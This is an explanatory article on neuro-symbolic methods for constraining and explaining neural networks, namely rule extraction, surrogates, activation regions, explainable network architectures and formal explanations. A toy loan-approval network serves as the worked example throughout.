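# Neuro-symbolic constraints on neural networks: local rules, global rule models and readable text

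## What local rules, constraints and global rule models are

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic systems, which use explicit statements in logic. A neural network can learn patterns that nobody could write down, but it stores them as numbers that no person can read. Logical rules are easy to read and check, but someone has to write them, and they work poorly on noisy inputs such as photographs. People who combine the two may want a readable description of what a network already does, or they may want the network to meet a requirement they set in advance. A bank that uses a network to decide on loans might want both a written account of who gets a loan and an assurance that loans will not go to anyone deep in debt.

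### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. Adjustable numbers called weights determine which output each input produces. During training, an algorithm changes the weights in small steps so that the outputs on a set of examples move closer to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary function, though usually a very large one.

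The function consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple operation to the sum. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), that operation is max(0, z), where z is the sum, so a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. A ReLU is therefore either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output that changes linearly with its inputs.

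The following network has two such units. It takes an applicant's income s and debt d, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and computes

score = 1 + max(0, s − 4) − 2·max(0, d − 5)

It approves the loan if the score is at least 2. The score starts at 1, each unit of income above 4 adds one point, and each unit of debt above 5 subtracts two. An applicant with income 8 and debt 6 scores 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 and gets the loan, while an applicant with income 4.5 and no debt scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and does not.

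The lender's one firm requirement is that nobody with debt above 7 gets a loan, and the network violates it. For s = 10 and d = 7.2, the income unit gives 6 and the debt unit gives 2.2, so the score is 1 + 6 − 4.4 = 2.6, which is an approval. The formula allows this because enough income can always outweigh a little more debt. Above a debt of 5, the approval condition simplifies to s ≥ 2d − 5, so the forbidden approvals fill a thin triangle in one corner of the input space, starting at income 9 and debt 7 and ending at income 10 and debt 7.5. A few spot checks would probably miss them.

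### Rules and concepts

A logical rule has a condition and a conclusion that follows whenever the condition holds. The condition can join simpler tests with "and", "or" and "not", but methods that extract rules from a model typically use only "and" (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*). The loan network always follows the rule "If income is below 5, then decline", because the score can't reach 2 when income is below 5.

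A local rule is an if-then statement that describes or determines the output within one region of the input space or, in some methods, for one hidden unit inside the network. Regions that together fill the whole input space form a partition. A global rule model combines local rules so that every possible input gets an output. It can be an unordered set of rules, or an ordered list in which the first rule whose condition holds determines the output.

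People can write rules directly about income and debt because they understand those quantities, but nobody can write a useful rule about a single pixel of a video frame. Rules for such inputs need concepts, which are human-named properties, such as "red light", that a network predicts and people then use in rules. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, use a burglar alarm as their example. One network estimates from camera footage whether a burglary is under way, another estimates from a seismic sensor whether there is an earthquake, and the rule contains only the terms "burglary", "earthquake" and "alarm".

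### Constraints go in, rules come out

The statements "if debt is above 7, then decline" and "if income is below 5, then decline" have the same form but serve different purposes. The one about debt is a constraint, a requirement on the outputs, and the network's failure to meet it is a fault in the network. The one about income is a description that someone drew from the network. Had it been false, the description would have needed correcting, not the network.

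Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, compare a constraint to a specification, since it restricts which predictions are admissible. One street-scene dataset they describe has very simple constraints, like "a traffic light cannot walk towards anything". These constraints, and those in the other benchmarks they review, concern only the outputs. The lender's constraint also mentions an input, so somebody has to check that every input leaves at least one permitted output. That is easy here, because declining is always allowed. But if the lender also required that everyone with income above 9 get a loan, there would be no permitted output for an applicant with income 9.5 and debt 7.2, and training could not fix that.

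How strictly a constraint is enforced depends on where it is applied. A soft constraint adds a penalty during training, which makes violations rarer. A hard constraint is built into the model's structure or enforced by correcting its output, so the final output cannot violate it.

In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 and sorted them by when the logic is used. In 79 studies, researchers extracted rules from a trained network and left the network unchanged. In 71, they injected knowledge during learning. The remaining 123 describe hybrids, in which logical reasoning is part of the calculation from input to output.

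The same sentence can serve in more than one of these roles. Derkinderen and colleagues first treat "the alarm sounds if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake" as a constraint. Three networks predict burglary, earthquake and alarm separately, and training penalises them when their predictions violate the sentence. The predictions may still violate it once the networks are in use. The sentence then becomes a definition. Only the burglary and earthquake networks remain, and the system calculates the alarm from their outputs, so the alarm cannot contradict them. If the networks give burglary a probability of 0.6 and earthquake 0.1, and the two are independent, the alarm has probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64.

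### Surrogates and executed rules

A surrogate is a readable model that someone fits to imitate a network, while the network goes on making the decisions. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) separates global surrogates, which approximate the network over the whole training data, from local ones, which approximate it around a single input. For the loan network, a global surrogate could be this list:

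1. If income is below 5, decline.
2. If debt is above 7.5, decline.
3. If income is at least 5 and debt is at most 5, approve.
4. Otherwise, decline.

This list never approves anyone with debt above 5, let alone above 7. A compliance officer who checked the list against the lender's constraint would find no violation, but the network would still approve the applicant with income 10 and debt 7.2. Adding "if debt is above 7, decline" to the top of the list would not change this, because the network would compute the same scores.

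An executed rule is one the system uses to compute its output. If the bank's software ran the four-line list in place of the network, or applied the debt rule to every approval before it went out, changing the rule would change who gets a loan. The rule gives this control because it is part of the computation. A surrogate is not, so editing it would not change the network's decisions, even if it matched the network on every input ever tried.

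The best-known case against relying on surrogates is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model and make it redundant, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. An explanation can also match the model's outputs without reflecting how the model produced them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She proposes using readable rules to make the decisions instead, and reports that a three-rule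 model based on age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

Readable models are sometimes less accurate, though. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input. The black box had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917, against 0.900 for the interpretable model. Predictors built from explanations of the black box performed nearly as well as the black box itself, so a black box plus explanations seems a reasonable option on those datasets. The paper acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation could also score well for the wrong reasons. These results concern accuracy and understanding, and don't change the point about control.

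Executed rules that use concepts can give wrong outputs when the concepts are predicted wrongly. In the alarm system, the rule always holds between the predicted burglary and the alarm, but if the camera network mistakes a cat for a burglar, the rule sets off the alarm. Training can also produce a reasoning shortcut, in which the labels are correct and the constraint holds, but the concepts don't have their intended meanings.

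### Fidelity, coverage and violation ratio

Three measures are common in this field, and the loan network is simple enough to calculate them exactly. The calculations use 10,000 hypothetical applicants spread evenly over all combinations of income and debt.

Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule or rule set applies. "If income is below 5, decline" applies to 5,000 applicants, so its coverage is 50%. The first three rules in the list together apply to 8,750, or 87.5%.

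Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a rule model gives the same output as the network it describes. The first three rules match the network on every applicant they cover. The fourth declines the remaining 1,250 applicants, but the network approves half of them. The full list therefore agrees with the network on 9,375 applicants, a fidelity of 93.75%.

The violation ratio is the share of outputs that break the constraint. Here it is 0.25%, because 25 of the 10,000 applicants fall in the thin triangle. Only the "otherwise" line covers these 25. A better surrogate might copy the network everywhere except in that triangle. Its fidelity would be 99.75%, but it would show none of the violations. Even a high fidelity score is therefore poor evidence that a network obeys a constraint.

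Each figure also depends on what one counts. The same 25 violations are 0.8% of the 3,125 approvals. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns systems that learn by trial and error, counts violations by episode, a complete run at a task. One forbidden action makes the whole episode a violation, so this rate can't be compared with a rate per output. Many papers report only accuracy, and *Position* (2026), which argues for adding logical solvers to neural ones, encourages benchmark designers to publish a violation rate as well.

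Fidelity measures how often an extracted model agrees with the network, while accuracy measures how often a model is correct. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) extracted a decision tree from a network trained on heart-disease records. On test cases, the tree had 94.1% fidelity to the network and 81.8% accuracy, compared with 84.5% accuracy for the network.

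The measures also trade off against each other. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, fitted simple linear surrogates to a network on a two-input toy problem and varied the size of the neighbourhood each had to describe. Smaller neighbourhoods gave higher fidelity for the same simplicity. The explanation also changed, with one input counting in favour of the outcome over the widest neighbourhood but against it over narrower ones. A local rule is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the region it covers.

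### From expert systems to hybrids

The first widely known rule-based AI systems were expert systems, which executed hand-written rules. Stan and colleagues cite Dendral and MYCIN as examples. MYCIN, a medical system, could show which rules had led to a diagnosis. Such systems were transparent but brittle and hard to scale, and from the 1990s attention moved to models that learn from data.

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes an early attempt to connect rules with neural networks. Towell and Shavlik inserted rules into a network, trained it on examples, and then extracted the corrected rules. Their KBANN system inserted the rules by turning them into weights. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, explain that a network with suitably restricted weights can follow rules exactly. For instance,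 it can encode "A if B and C" by giving B and C a weight of 1 each and switching on the unit for A when the weighted sum exceeds 1.5. Training then changes the weights, so they match the rules less exactly. Towell and Shavlik warned that extracted rules can leave out things the network does and add things it does not do.

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, the program behind the heart-disease tree, removed the need to inspect a network's internals. It queried the network and fitted a decision tree to the outputs, so it could work on almost any opaque model. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the label "explainable AI", which dates from about 2016, grew out of this line of approximation. Stan and colleagues find that since 2020 work on extraction has levelled off while work on injection and hybrids has grown. In that sense, part of the field has returned to executed rules, with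 neural networks now supplying the facts to which the rules are applied.

Someone who wants to take a network like the lender's from bare weights to a tested constraint has six things to do, in roughly this order:

1. Divide the input space into regions within which the network behaves simply.
2. Read a local rule from each region, or from each hidden unit.
3. Constrain the outputs, through a penalty in training or a guarantee on the final answer. Retraining changes the weights, so any rules from step 2 then need reading again.
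4. Combine the local rules into a global rule model, and decide what happens where they overlap or leave gaps.
5. Translate that model into text that a loan officer or an applicant can follow.
6. Test whether the constraint has changed the decisions, and whether the network now obeys it for the intended reason.

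## Dividing a neural network into regions

A formula that covers a whole network is usually too long to read or wrong in places, but within a well-chosen region the network may follow a formula that fits on one line. A ReLU network already has such regions, and anyone with its weights can calculate them. An engineer can also build a partition into the architecture, or train a second network to send each input to one of several simple models. One recent project divides up the text inside a language model.

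### The regions a ReLU network already has

The loan network's income unit is on when s is above 4, and its debt unit is on when d is above 5. The activation pattern of an input is the list of units that are on for it, and all inputs with the same pattern form an activation region. No unit switches inside a region, so each unit that is on equals the sum it passes through and each unit that is off equals 0. The score is then a linear formula. With both units on, for example, it is 1 + (s − 4) − 2(d − 5), or s − 2d + 7.

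| Income s | Debt d | Units on | Score | Share of input space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 4 | at most 5 | none | 1 | 20% |
| above 4 | at most 5 | income | s − 3 | 30% |
| at most 4 | above 5 | debt | 11 − 2d | 20% |
| above 4 | above 5 | both | s − 2d + 7 | 30% |

These exact formulas make it easier to find violations of the lender's constraint. Debts above 7 occur only in the two regions where the debt unit is on. In the one where the income unit is off, the score is 11 − 2d, which is below 1 for any debt above 5, so nobody there gets a loan. Any forbidden approval must therefore be in the region where both units are on, and only that region's formula needs checking.

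The same method works for deeper networks, as Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, show. Suppose a network has two hidden layers with weight matrices W₀ and W₁, and output weights w. For a given activation pattern, let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Within the region, the score changes with the inputs at the fixed rate

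w · D₂ · W₁ · D₁ · W₀

and a constant, which one calculates in the same way, completes the formula. Each region also has a simple shape, because every unit contributes one linear inequality and the region is where all of them hold. The condition for being in a region is therefore a list of inequalities joined by "and". In the loan network each inequality involves one input. In most networks each involves all of them, and a condition such as 0.3s − 0.7d > 1.2 tells a loan officer much less than "debt above 5".

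### How many regions there are

With two inputs, each unit in a single layer switches along a straight line. Suppose there are already m lines, no two of them parallel and no three meeting at a point. A new line crosses all m, which cuts it into m + 1 pieces, and each piece splits an existing region in two. Starting from one undivided plane, m lines produce C(m, 2) + m + 1 regions, where C(m, 2) is the number of ways to choose two lines out of m. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) uses this argument to introduce the general case. For n units and k inputs, the maximum is

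C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, report from a theorem of Zaslavsky. The loan network reaches its maximum of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If both of its units had tested income, their lines would have been parallel and there would be only three regions. For 100 units and 10 inputs, the maximum is about 1.9 × 10¹³.

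Adding layers can exponentially increase the maximum number of regions. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper, because it can map several parts of the input space onto the same values. Any boundary a later layer creates there then appears in all of those parts.

Trained networks seem to stay far below that maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved a bound on the average number of regions in randomly initialised networks, and the bound does not grow exponentially with depth. For N units and k inputs, the typical number is roughly Nᵏ/k!, however the units are arranged in layers. They then trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count started near N²/2, or about 1,800 for 60 units, and changed little over 20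 passes through the data. "Few" in the title is relative to the theoretical maximum, since Nᵏ/k! is about 2.8 × 10¹³ for 100 units and 10 inputs.

Published counts are also hard to compare, because authors define regions differently. Suppose the loan network had a third unit, max(0, s − 6), with an output weight of 0. The unit would not affect the score, but it would still switch at an income of 6, so the network would have six activation regions. It would still have only four linear regions, within each of which the score follows a single formula. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in common use. One small network in their paper has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition.

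They also show that counting regions is hard under all six definitions. Even with one hidden layer, finding the exact number is #P-hard, which means that no fast algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, even telling whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. Some existing programs list every region, in some cases by working outwards from one region to its neighbours, but these results suggest that such programs will not scale to large networks in general.

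### Regions with too little data

A description of a network's behaviour on real applicants can ignore the empty regions. Sudjianto and colleagues pass each training example through the network, record its activation pattern, and keep only the patterns that occur. This is fast, but the result may still be unreadable. They trained a network with four layers of 40 units on credit data from the scoring company FICO, with 35 inputs. About 7,900 training examples fell into 7,423 regions, nearly one region per example. In 98.2% of the regions, there was only one example or all the examples had the same outcome.

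The formula for such a region correctly describes what the network computes there, but there are almost no data to show whether the formula is sensible. Sudjianto and colleagues consider these formulas unreliable and merge the regions:

1. Group regions that are close together and have similar formulas.
2. Attach any group with too few examples (fewer than 30, say) to the nearest large one.
3. Fit a new linear model to the training data in each group.

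Over 100 repetitions on the FICO data, an average of 1.55 groups remained. The merged models had an average AUC of 0.805 on test data, against 0.800 for the network. The paper concludes that the network was needlessly complicated for this task and that logistic regression, a standard linear method, would have been enough. On artificial data in which one class forms a ring around the other, the merged models needed about nine groups, and the AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.872. Merging seems to preserve accuracy when the network has learned something nearly linear, and to reduce it otherwise.

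Their case study on home loans resembles the lender's problem. A network with two layers of five units predicted default from 55 inputs. It had 62 regions, 14 of which contained only one example or only one outcome. Merging regions reduced the number to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. In the largest group, with 85% of the loans, predictions depended mainly on credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. For a group of weak borrowers, 90% of whom had defaulted, the most important input was whether they were already behind on payments. In the safest group, it mattered whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis.

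A bank could discuss three formulas like these with a regulator, but they are new models fitted to the data, so they no longer describe the original network exactly. The bank also still needs the original network to determine which of the 62 regions a loan falls into, and a lookup table then gives the group. As a result, the conditions for using the readable formulas are not themselves readable. Sudjianto and colleagues also offer a smaller replacement, a network with three hidden units that starts from the three formulas. It had a test AUC of 0.837, but its units overlap, so each loan's score again mixes several formulas.

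### Partitions built into the architecture

An engineer can avoid unreadable conditions by choosing simple ones and building them into the network. *XAI and XNN Conversion* (Dalli and Pirrone, 2022), a US patent held by the Maltese company UMNAI, describes such a design, called an explainable neural network (XNN). It has two halves that work in parallel.

The first half, the conditional network, determines which region an input belongs to. Its first layer contains tests such as "x is above 10" or "y is at most 15". An aggregation layer joins these tests with "and" to form the condition for each region. A switch output layer then gives 1 for the region whose condition holds and 0 for the others.

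The second half, the prediction network, contains a local model for each region. These models are linear, but their inputs can include transformed features like x² or xy, so they can describe curves. The network multiplies each local model's output by that region's switch and adds up the products. For yes-or-no questions, a final step turns the sum into a probability.

The loan network is easy to rewrite in this form. The tests are "income above 4", "debt above 5" and their opposites, the aggregation layer forms the four combinations, and the local models are the four formulas in the table. For income 10 and debt 7.2, the formulas give 1, 7, −3.4 and 2.6. The switches are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the score is 2.6.

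This rewriting is exact because the loan network's regions are known. For a larger black box, Dalli and Pirrone describe an approximate process. The black box labels training data and artificial variations of it. An algorithm then divides these samples into a hierarchy of regions. Within each region, it creates more variations, has the black box label them, and fits a local model. The regions' conditions and the local models' coefficients become the weights of the XNN. If the XNN replaces the black box, its rules are executed, and a person can add a rule by hand as a separate region. Otherwise, the XNN is only a surrogate for the black box.

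The main advantage is control over the number of regions and the form of their conditions. One drawback is that separately fitted local models may disagree where their regions meet. In the loan network, the local models always agree at the boundaries. At an income of exactly 4, for example, both "1" and "s − 3" give a score of 1. The output of an XNN fitted from samples could jump at such a boundary, so that a tiny difference in income changes the decision. A bank would want to check for such jumps.

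According to the patent, XNNs are the first neural networks whose inner workings are all interpretable, and an XNN can be converted between several versions without changing what it computes. The second claim is plausible because the versions differ mainly in whether the local models sit in one connected network or in separate small ones. But equivalence between versions doesn't show how well the initial XNN matches the black box. The patent isn't a test of performance, and it is unclear whether anyone independent of UMNAI has measured the accuracy or fidelity of these networks against ordinary ones.

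### Learned routing

Simple tests on the inputs do not work for photographs, because no useful region has a boundary like "pixel 412 above 0.3". *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, Route, Interpret, Repeat, that learns the regions during training instead. It starts from a trained image classifier and a set of concepts, such as the colour of a bird's legs. Small models predict these concepts from the classifier's internal features.

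Each round trains an expert, a selector and a residual network. The expert is a simple model that predicts the class from the concepts and also yields a logic formula. The selector is a neural network that takes the concepts of an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at least 0.5, the image goes to the expert. Otherwise it goes to the residual network, which learns the difference between the classifier's output and the expert's. The residual network then becomes the black box for the next round, with a new selector and a new expert.

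The selector and expert of round k learn together. For an image with pixels x and concepts c, their loss is

ℓ(fₖ₋₁(x), gₖ(c)) · πₖ(c) · (1 − π₁(c)) · … · (1 − πₖ₋₁(c))

Here fₖ₋₁ is the black box from the previous round, gₖ is the expert, and the π's are the selectors. The term ℓ mostly measures the gap between the expert's prediction and the black box's, though it also includes the true label and a preference for using few concepts. The product of the other factors is the probability that all earlier selectors reject the image and this one accepts it. If the first selector outputs 0.3 and the second 0.9, the image counts towards the second expert with weight (1 − 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.63.

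Training minimises the average of this loss after dividing it by the expert's coverage (the average output of its selector). That alone would reward a selector for accepting only a few easy images, so each expert has a coverage target τ, and training adds a penalty proportional to max(0, τ − coverage)². The targets were 0.2 for each of the six experts on bird photographs, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.15 for the three experts on chest X-rays. Half of the total weight goes to a version of the loss that counts all images equally, because an expert could otherwise specialise in the wrong subset before learning anything useful.

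The rounds stop when the experts together cover at least 90% of the images or the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200) and 50 kinds of animal (Awa2), two sets of skin lesion images (HAM10000 and SIIM-ISIC), and chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lungs (MIMIC-CXR). They used ResNet and ViT, two types of image classifier, for the birds and animals. They report accuracy for the birds and animals and AUC for the medical images.

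| Dataset and black box | Black box | Experts only | Share covered by experts | Experts plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Birds, ViT | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Animals, ResNet | 0.89 | 0.87 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Animals, ViT | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, SIIM-ISIC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 |
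| Chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the experts do not hurt the black box's performance rests on a comparison that favors the experts. The black box's score includes every image, while the experts' score leaves out the images they don't cover, which are the hardest. The fair comparison is between the black box and the last column, which is 2 to 5 points lower. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for interpretable predictions on more than 90% of the images. A rival method, which corrects a single interpretable model with a residual network trained on all the data, scored slightly higher than the last column on most of the datasets. But it applies the correction to every image, so no prediction comes from the interpretable model alone.

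An explanation would be most useful for the remaining images. For birds with the ResNet, the last residual network appears to be right about two-thirds of the time, although this estimate is imprecise because the figures are rounded. The original classifier also did badly on the images that reached the residual networks, so the method seems to have isolated cases that were already hard. A lender who used it could give readable grounds for most decisions, but not for the difficult ones.

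Several experts can also give more specific explanations than one. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert relied on grey legs, another on a solid belly pattern, and a third on a multicoloured back, while a single interpretable model used the same concepts for every bird of the species. But the regions are harder to describe than in an XNN, because the selectors that assign images to experts are neural networks. Each expert's formula is readable, but a complete local rule would also include the condition under which the formula applies, which nobody has written down.

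### Dividing the text inside a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention mechanism gives each earlier position in the text a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In *First Experiments with Localist Language Models*, Diederich (2025) divides the positions into blocks and tries to keep attention within them. These blocks are parts of one text rather than regions of the input space, so the division doesn't guarantee that a local rule holds within each block. The hope is that attention confined to a meaningful block, such as the legal citations in a document, would be easier to describe with rules.

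Each block in the experiments was a run of five consecutive tokens, chosen without regard to meaning. The model was small, with two layers and about 23 million weights, and was trained on about two million tokens of Wikipedia text. A locality setting, λ, controls a penalty on the weights that determine attention. It ranges from 0, which applies no penalty and gives an ordinary, or "distributed", model, to 1, which applies the strongest penalty and gives a "localist" model.

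Diederich used entropy, in bits, to measure how widely attention was spread. An entropy of H bits corresponds to the spread of equal attention to 2ᴴ positions. He also measured accuracy at predicting the next word, and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Locality λ | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of positions | Perplexity | Accuracy |
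|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.36 | 41 | 8.51 | 79.4% |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 129 | 9.81 | 76.6% |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 141 | 4.65 | 84.7% |
| 0.4 | 7.17 | 144 | 4.67 | 84.9% |
| 0.0 | 7.18 | 145 | 4.66 | 84.1% |

Diederich emphasises the setting of 0.6, which he says combines the best performance with better interpretability, but the table does not support this very well. At 0.6, attention is almost as spread out as in the ordinary model, and the difference in perplexity is well within the variation between training runs. Attention is clearly more concentrated only at settings close to 1, and at 1.0 perplexity is almost twice as high. Even at 1.0, attention is spread over the equivalent of 41 positions. Attention confined to blocks of five could cover at most five positions, or 2.3 bits of entropy, so the strongest setting did not confine it to the blocks.

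Diederich's experiments are, for now, weak evidence that a language model can be divided in a way that supports rules. He presents λ as a setting that users can change without retraining, but the performance figures come from five models, each trained at a different setting. His "pointer fidelity" is meant to be the share of attention on positions that a rule specifies, not fidelity to a network. A share can't exceed 1, yet his measure reaches 5.40 because of how he weights the positions. The penalty is also puzzling, because it pushes some attention weights towards zero, and weights of exactly zero would spread attention evenly instead of concentrating it. An accuracy near 85% seems too high for such a small model on Wikipedia text, so part of the answer may have leaked into the test. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

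### Boundaries that move after retraining

Training a network to obey a constraint changes its weights, which can change its regions. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a sufficiently small change to the weights cannot reduce the number of linear regions, though it can shift their boundaries. Training again from the start is a larger change. In the 100 repetitions by Sudjianto and colleagues, the number of merged groups for the ring-shaped data averaged 9.4 with a standard deviation of 3.0, so one analyst could easily report seven groups and another twelve after following the same procedure. Even two runs that produce the same number of groups could put the boundaries in different places.

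Suppose retraining makes the loan network's debt unit subtract three points per unit of debt instead of two. The score for income 10 and debt 7 falls to 1 + 6 − 6 = 1, and nobody with debt above 7 gets a loan, so the network now meets the lender's constraint. All four regions stay where they were, and only the formulas for debts above 5 change.

Retraining could also have left the weight at two and lowered the debt unit's threshold from 5 to 4.5. The score for income 10 and debt 7 is then exactly 2, and any more debt brings it below the approval line, so this network also meets the constraint. But the change moves the boundary, and an applicant with income 5.2 and debt 4.8 is now on the other side of it. The original network and the one with the steeper penalty both give this applicant a score of 2.2 and approve the loan, while the network with the lower threshold gives 1.6 and declines it.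 The rule "if income is at least 5 and debt is at most 5, approve" is therefore true of the first two networks but false of the third, even though the lender's constraint concerns only debts above 7.

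## Reading a rule from each region or unit

Turning a region's formula into a rule means converting its score into a decision. For the loan network, this only requires finding when each formula reaches the approval line of 2.

| Income s | Debt d | Score | When the network approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 4 | at most 5 | 1 | never |
| above 4 | at most 5 | s − 3 | if s ≥ 5 |
| at most 4 | above 5 | 11 − 2d | never |
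| above 4 | above 5 | s − 2d + 7 | if s ≥ 2d − 5 |

These rules match the network on every possible applicant, because they follow from its weights by algebra. This doesn't work for most networks, because they have too many regions, their inputs are pixels, or a vendor keeps the weights secret. In those cases people fit rules to samples, prove them with a solver, or write them about hidden units instead of inputs. How far anyone can trust the rule depends on which method they used.

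### Replacing a slanted rule with a box

The last rule in the table is exact but awkward, because it compares income with twice the debt. A loan officer would prefer a separate limit on each. Decision trees and many other rule learners also test one input at a time, so their rules describe boxes. One box that fits inside the slanted region is "if income is at least 7 and debt is at most 6, approve".

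A single calculation shows that this box is safe. In this region the score rises with income and falls with debt, so the lowest-scoring applicant in the box has income 7 and debt 6. That applicant scores 7 − 12 + 7 = 2, which is just enough for approval, so the network approves everyone in the box.

Of the 10,000 hypothetical applicants, the network approves 625 in this region, and the box covers only 300 of them. For example, the network approves someone with income 6 and debt 5.2, who falls outside the box. The 325 missed approvals include all 25 that violate the lender's constraint, so the box hides the fault, as the surrogate list did.

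Coverage increases slowly as boxes are added. The approvals in this region form a triangle, and boxes inside it always leave small triangles uncovered along the slanted edge. With n boxes, at most n/(n + 1) of the triangle can be covered, so three boxes can cover 75% of it, and covering 99% takes 99 boxes.

### Sampling around one input

Someone who can't see the weights can still query the network. LORE, a method that Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced, explains one decision at a time in this way. For a loan applicant, it works as follows:

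1. Make 500 copies of the applicant and change them over ten rounds. Each round keeps the best copies, swaps some values between pairs of them, and replaces some values at random. The best copies are those that stay close to the original applicant and get the same decision from the black box.
2. Do the same with another 500 copies, this time favouring those that get the opposite decision.
3. Fit a small decision tree to the black box's decisions on all 1,000 neighbours.
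4. Follow the original applicant's path through the tree. The tests along it, joined by "and", form the local rule.
5. Find the paths that lead to the opposite decision, and keep those on which the applicant fails the fewest tests. These give counterfactual rules, which describe what would have to change.

In one of the paper's examples, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 does not get a loan. The rule is "if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, deny". Two other paths through the tree lead to a loan after a single change, either an income above 900 or a different job. Two more paths each require two changes, so LORE leaves them out.

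Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on census records, COMPAS data about defendants, and German credit data, with neural networks and two other kinds of model as black boxes. On average, LORE's tree gave the same decision as the black box for 96.2% of the people it was meant to explain. For the other 3.8%, the rule justified a decision that the black box had not made. When the researchers changed a person's data as the counterfactual rule suggested, the black box agreed with the tree's new decision only 58.8% of the time. The best of the four simpler ways of choosing neighbours that they tried reached 50.1%. Before telling applicants what to change, a bank should run the changed application through the network, which takes one query.

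The tree's fidelity on the neighbours was 0.993, measured with the F1 score (which balances false positives against missed ones). But LORE had fitted the tree to those same neighbours, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the tree works for other people. Suppose LORE explains the approval of a loan applicant with income 9 and debt 5.5, and none of the neighbours has debt above 6. The rule "if income is at least 7, approve" then fits every neighbour it covers. But because debt made no difference in the sample, the rule doesn't mention it, and so wrongly approves an applicant with income 7 and debt 7, whose score is 0.

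Sampling also makes the rules unstable. Guidotti and colleagues explained each decision ten times and measured how much the rules' inputs overlapped, dividing the number of inputs that two rules share by the number that appear in either. For neural networks, the average overlap was 0.69 on the German credit data and about 0.8 on the other two datasets. The same applicant could therefore receive different reasons on different days even if the network had not changed. Anchor, a rival method that adds conditions until a rule's estimated precision reaches 95%, was less stable in all of these comparisons.

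### Proving that a rule holds

A formal explanation replaces the sample with a proof. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a definition under which an explanation is a set of inputs that, once fixed at their current values, guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are. If the current input is v, the network's decision on it is c, and X is the set of fixed inputs, then

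for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then the network's output on x is c

The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any input would break the guarantee. For the loan applicant with income 4.5 and no debt, income alone is an explanation, because an applicant with that income is rejected at any level of debt. Explaining an approval always takes both inputs, because enough debt leads to a rejection even with income 10, and an income of 0 leads to a rejection even with no debt.

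A program can find such a set by starting with all the inputs and trying to release them one at a time. At each step, a solver checks whether varying the released inputs can change the decision. The input stays released if the solver proves that the decision can't change, and goes back into the explanation if the solver finds a way to change it.

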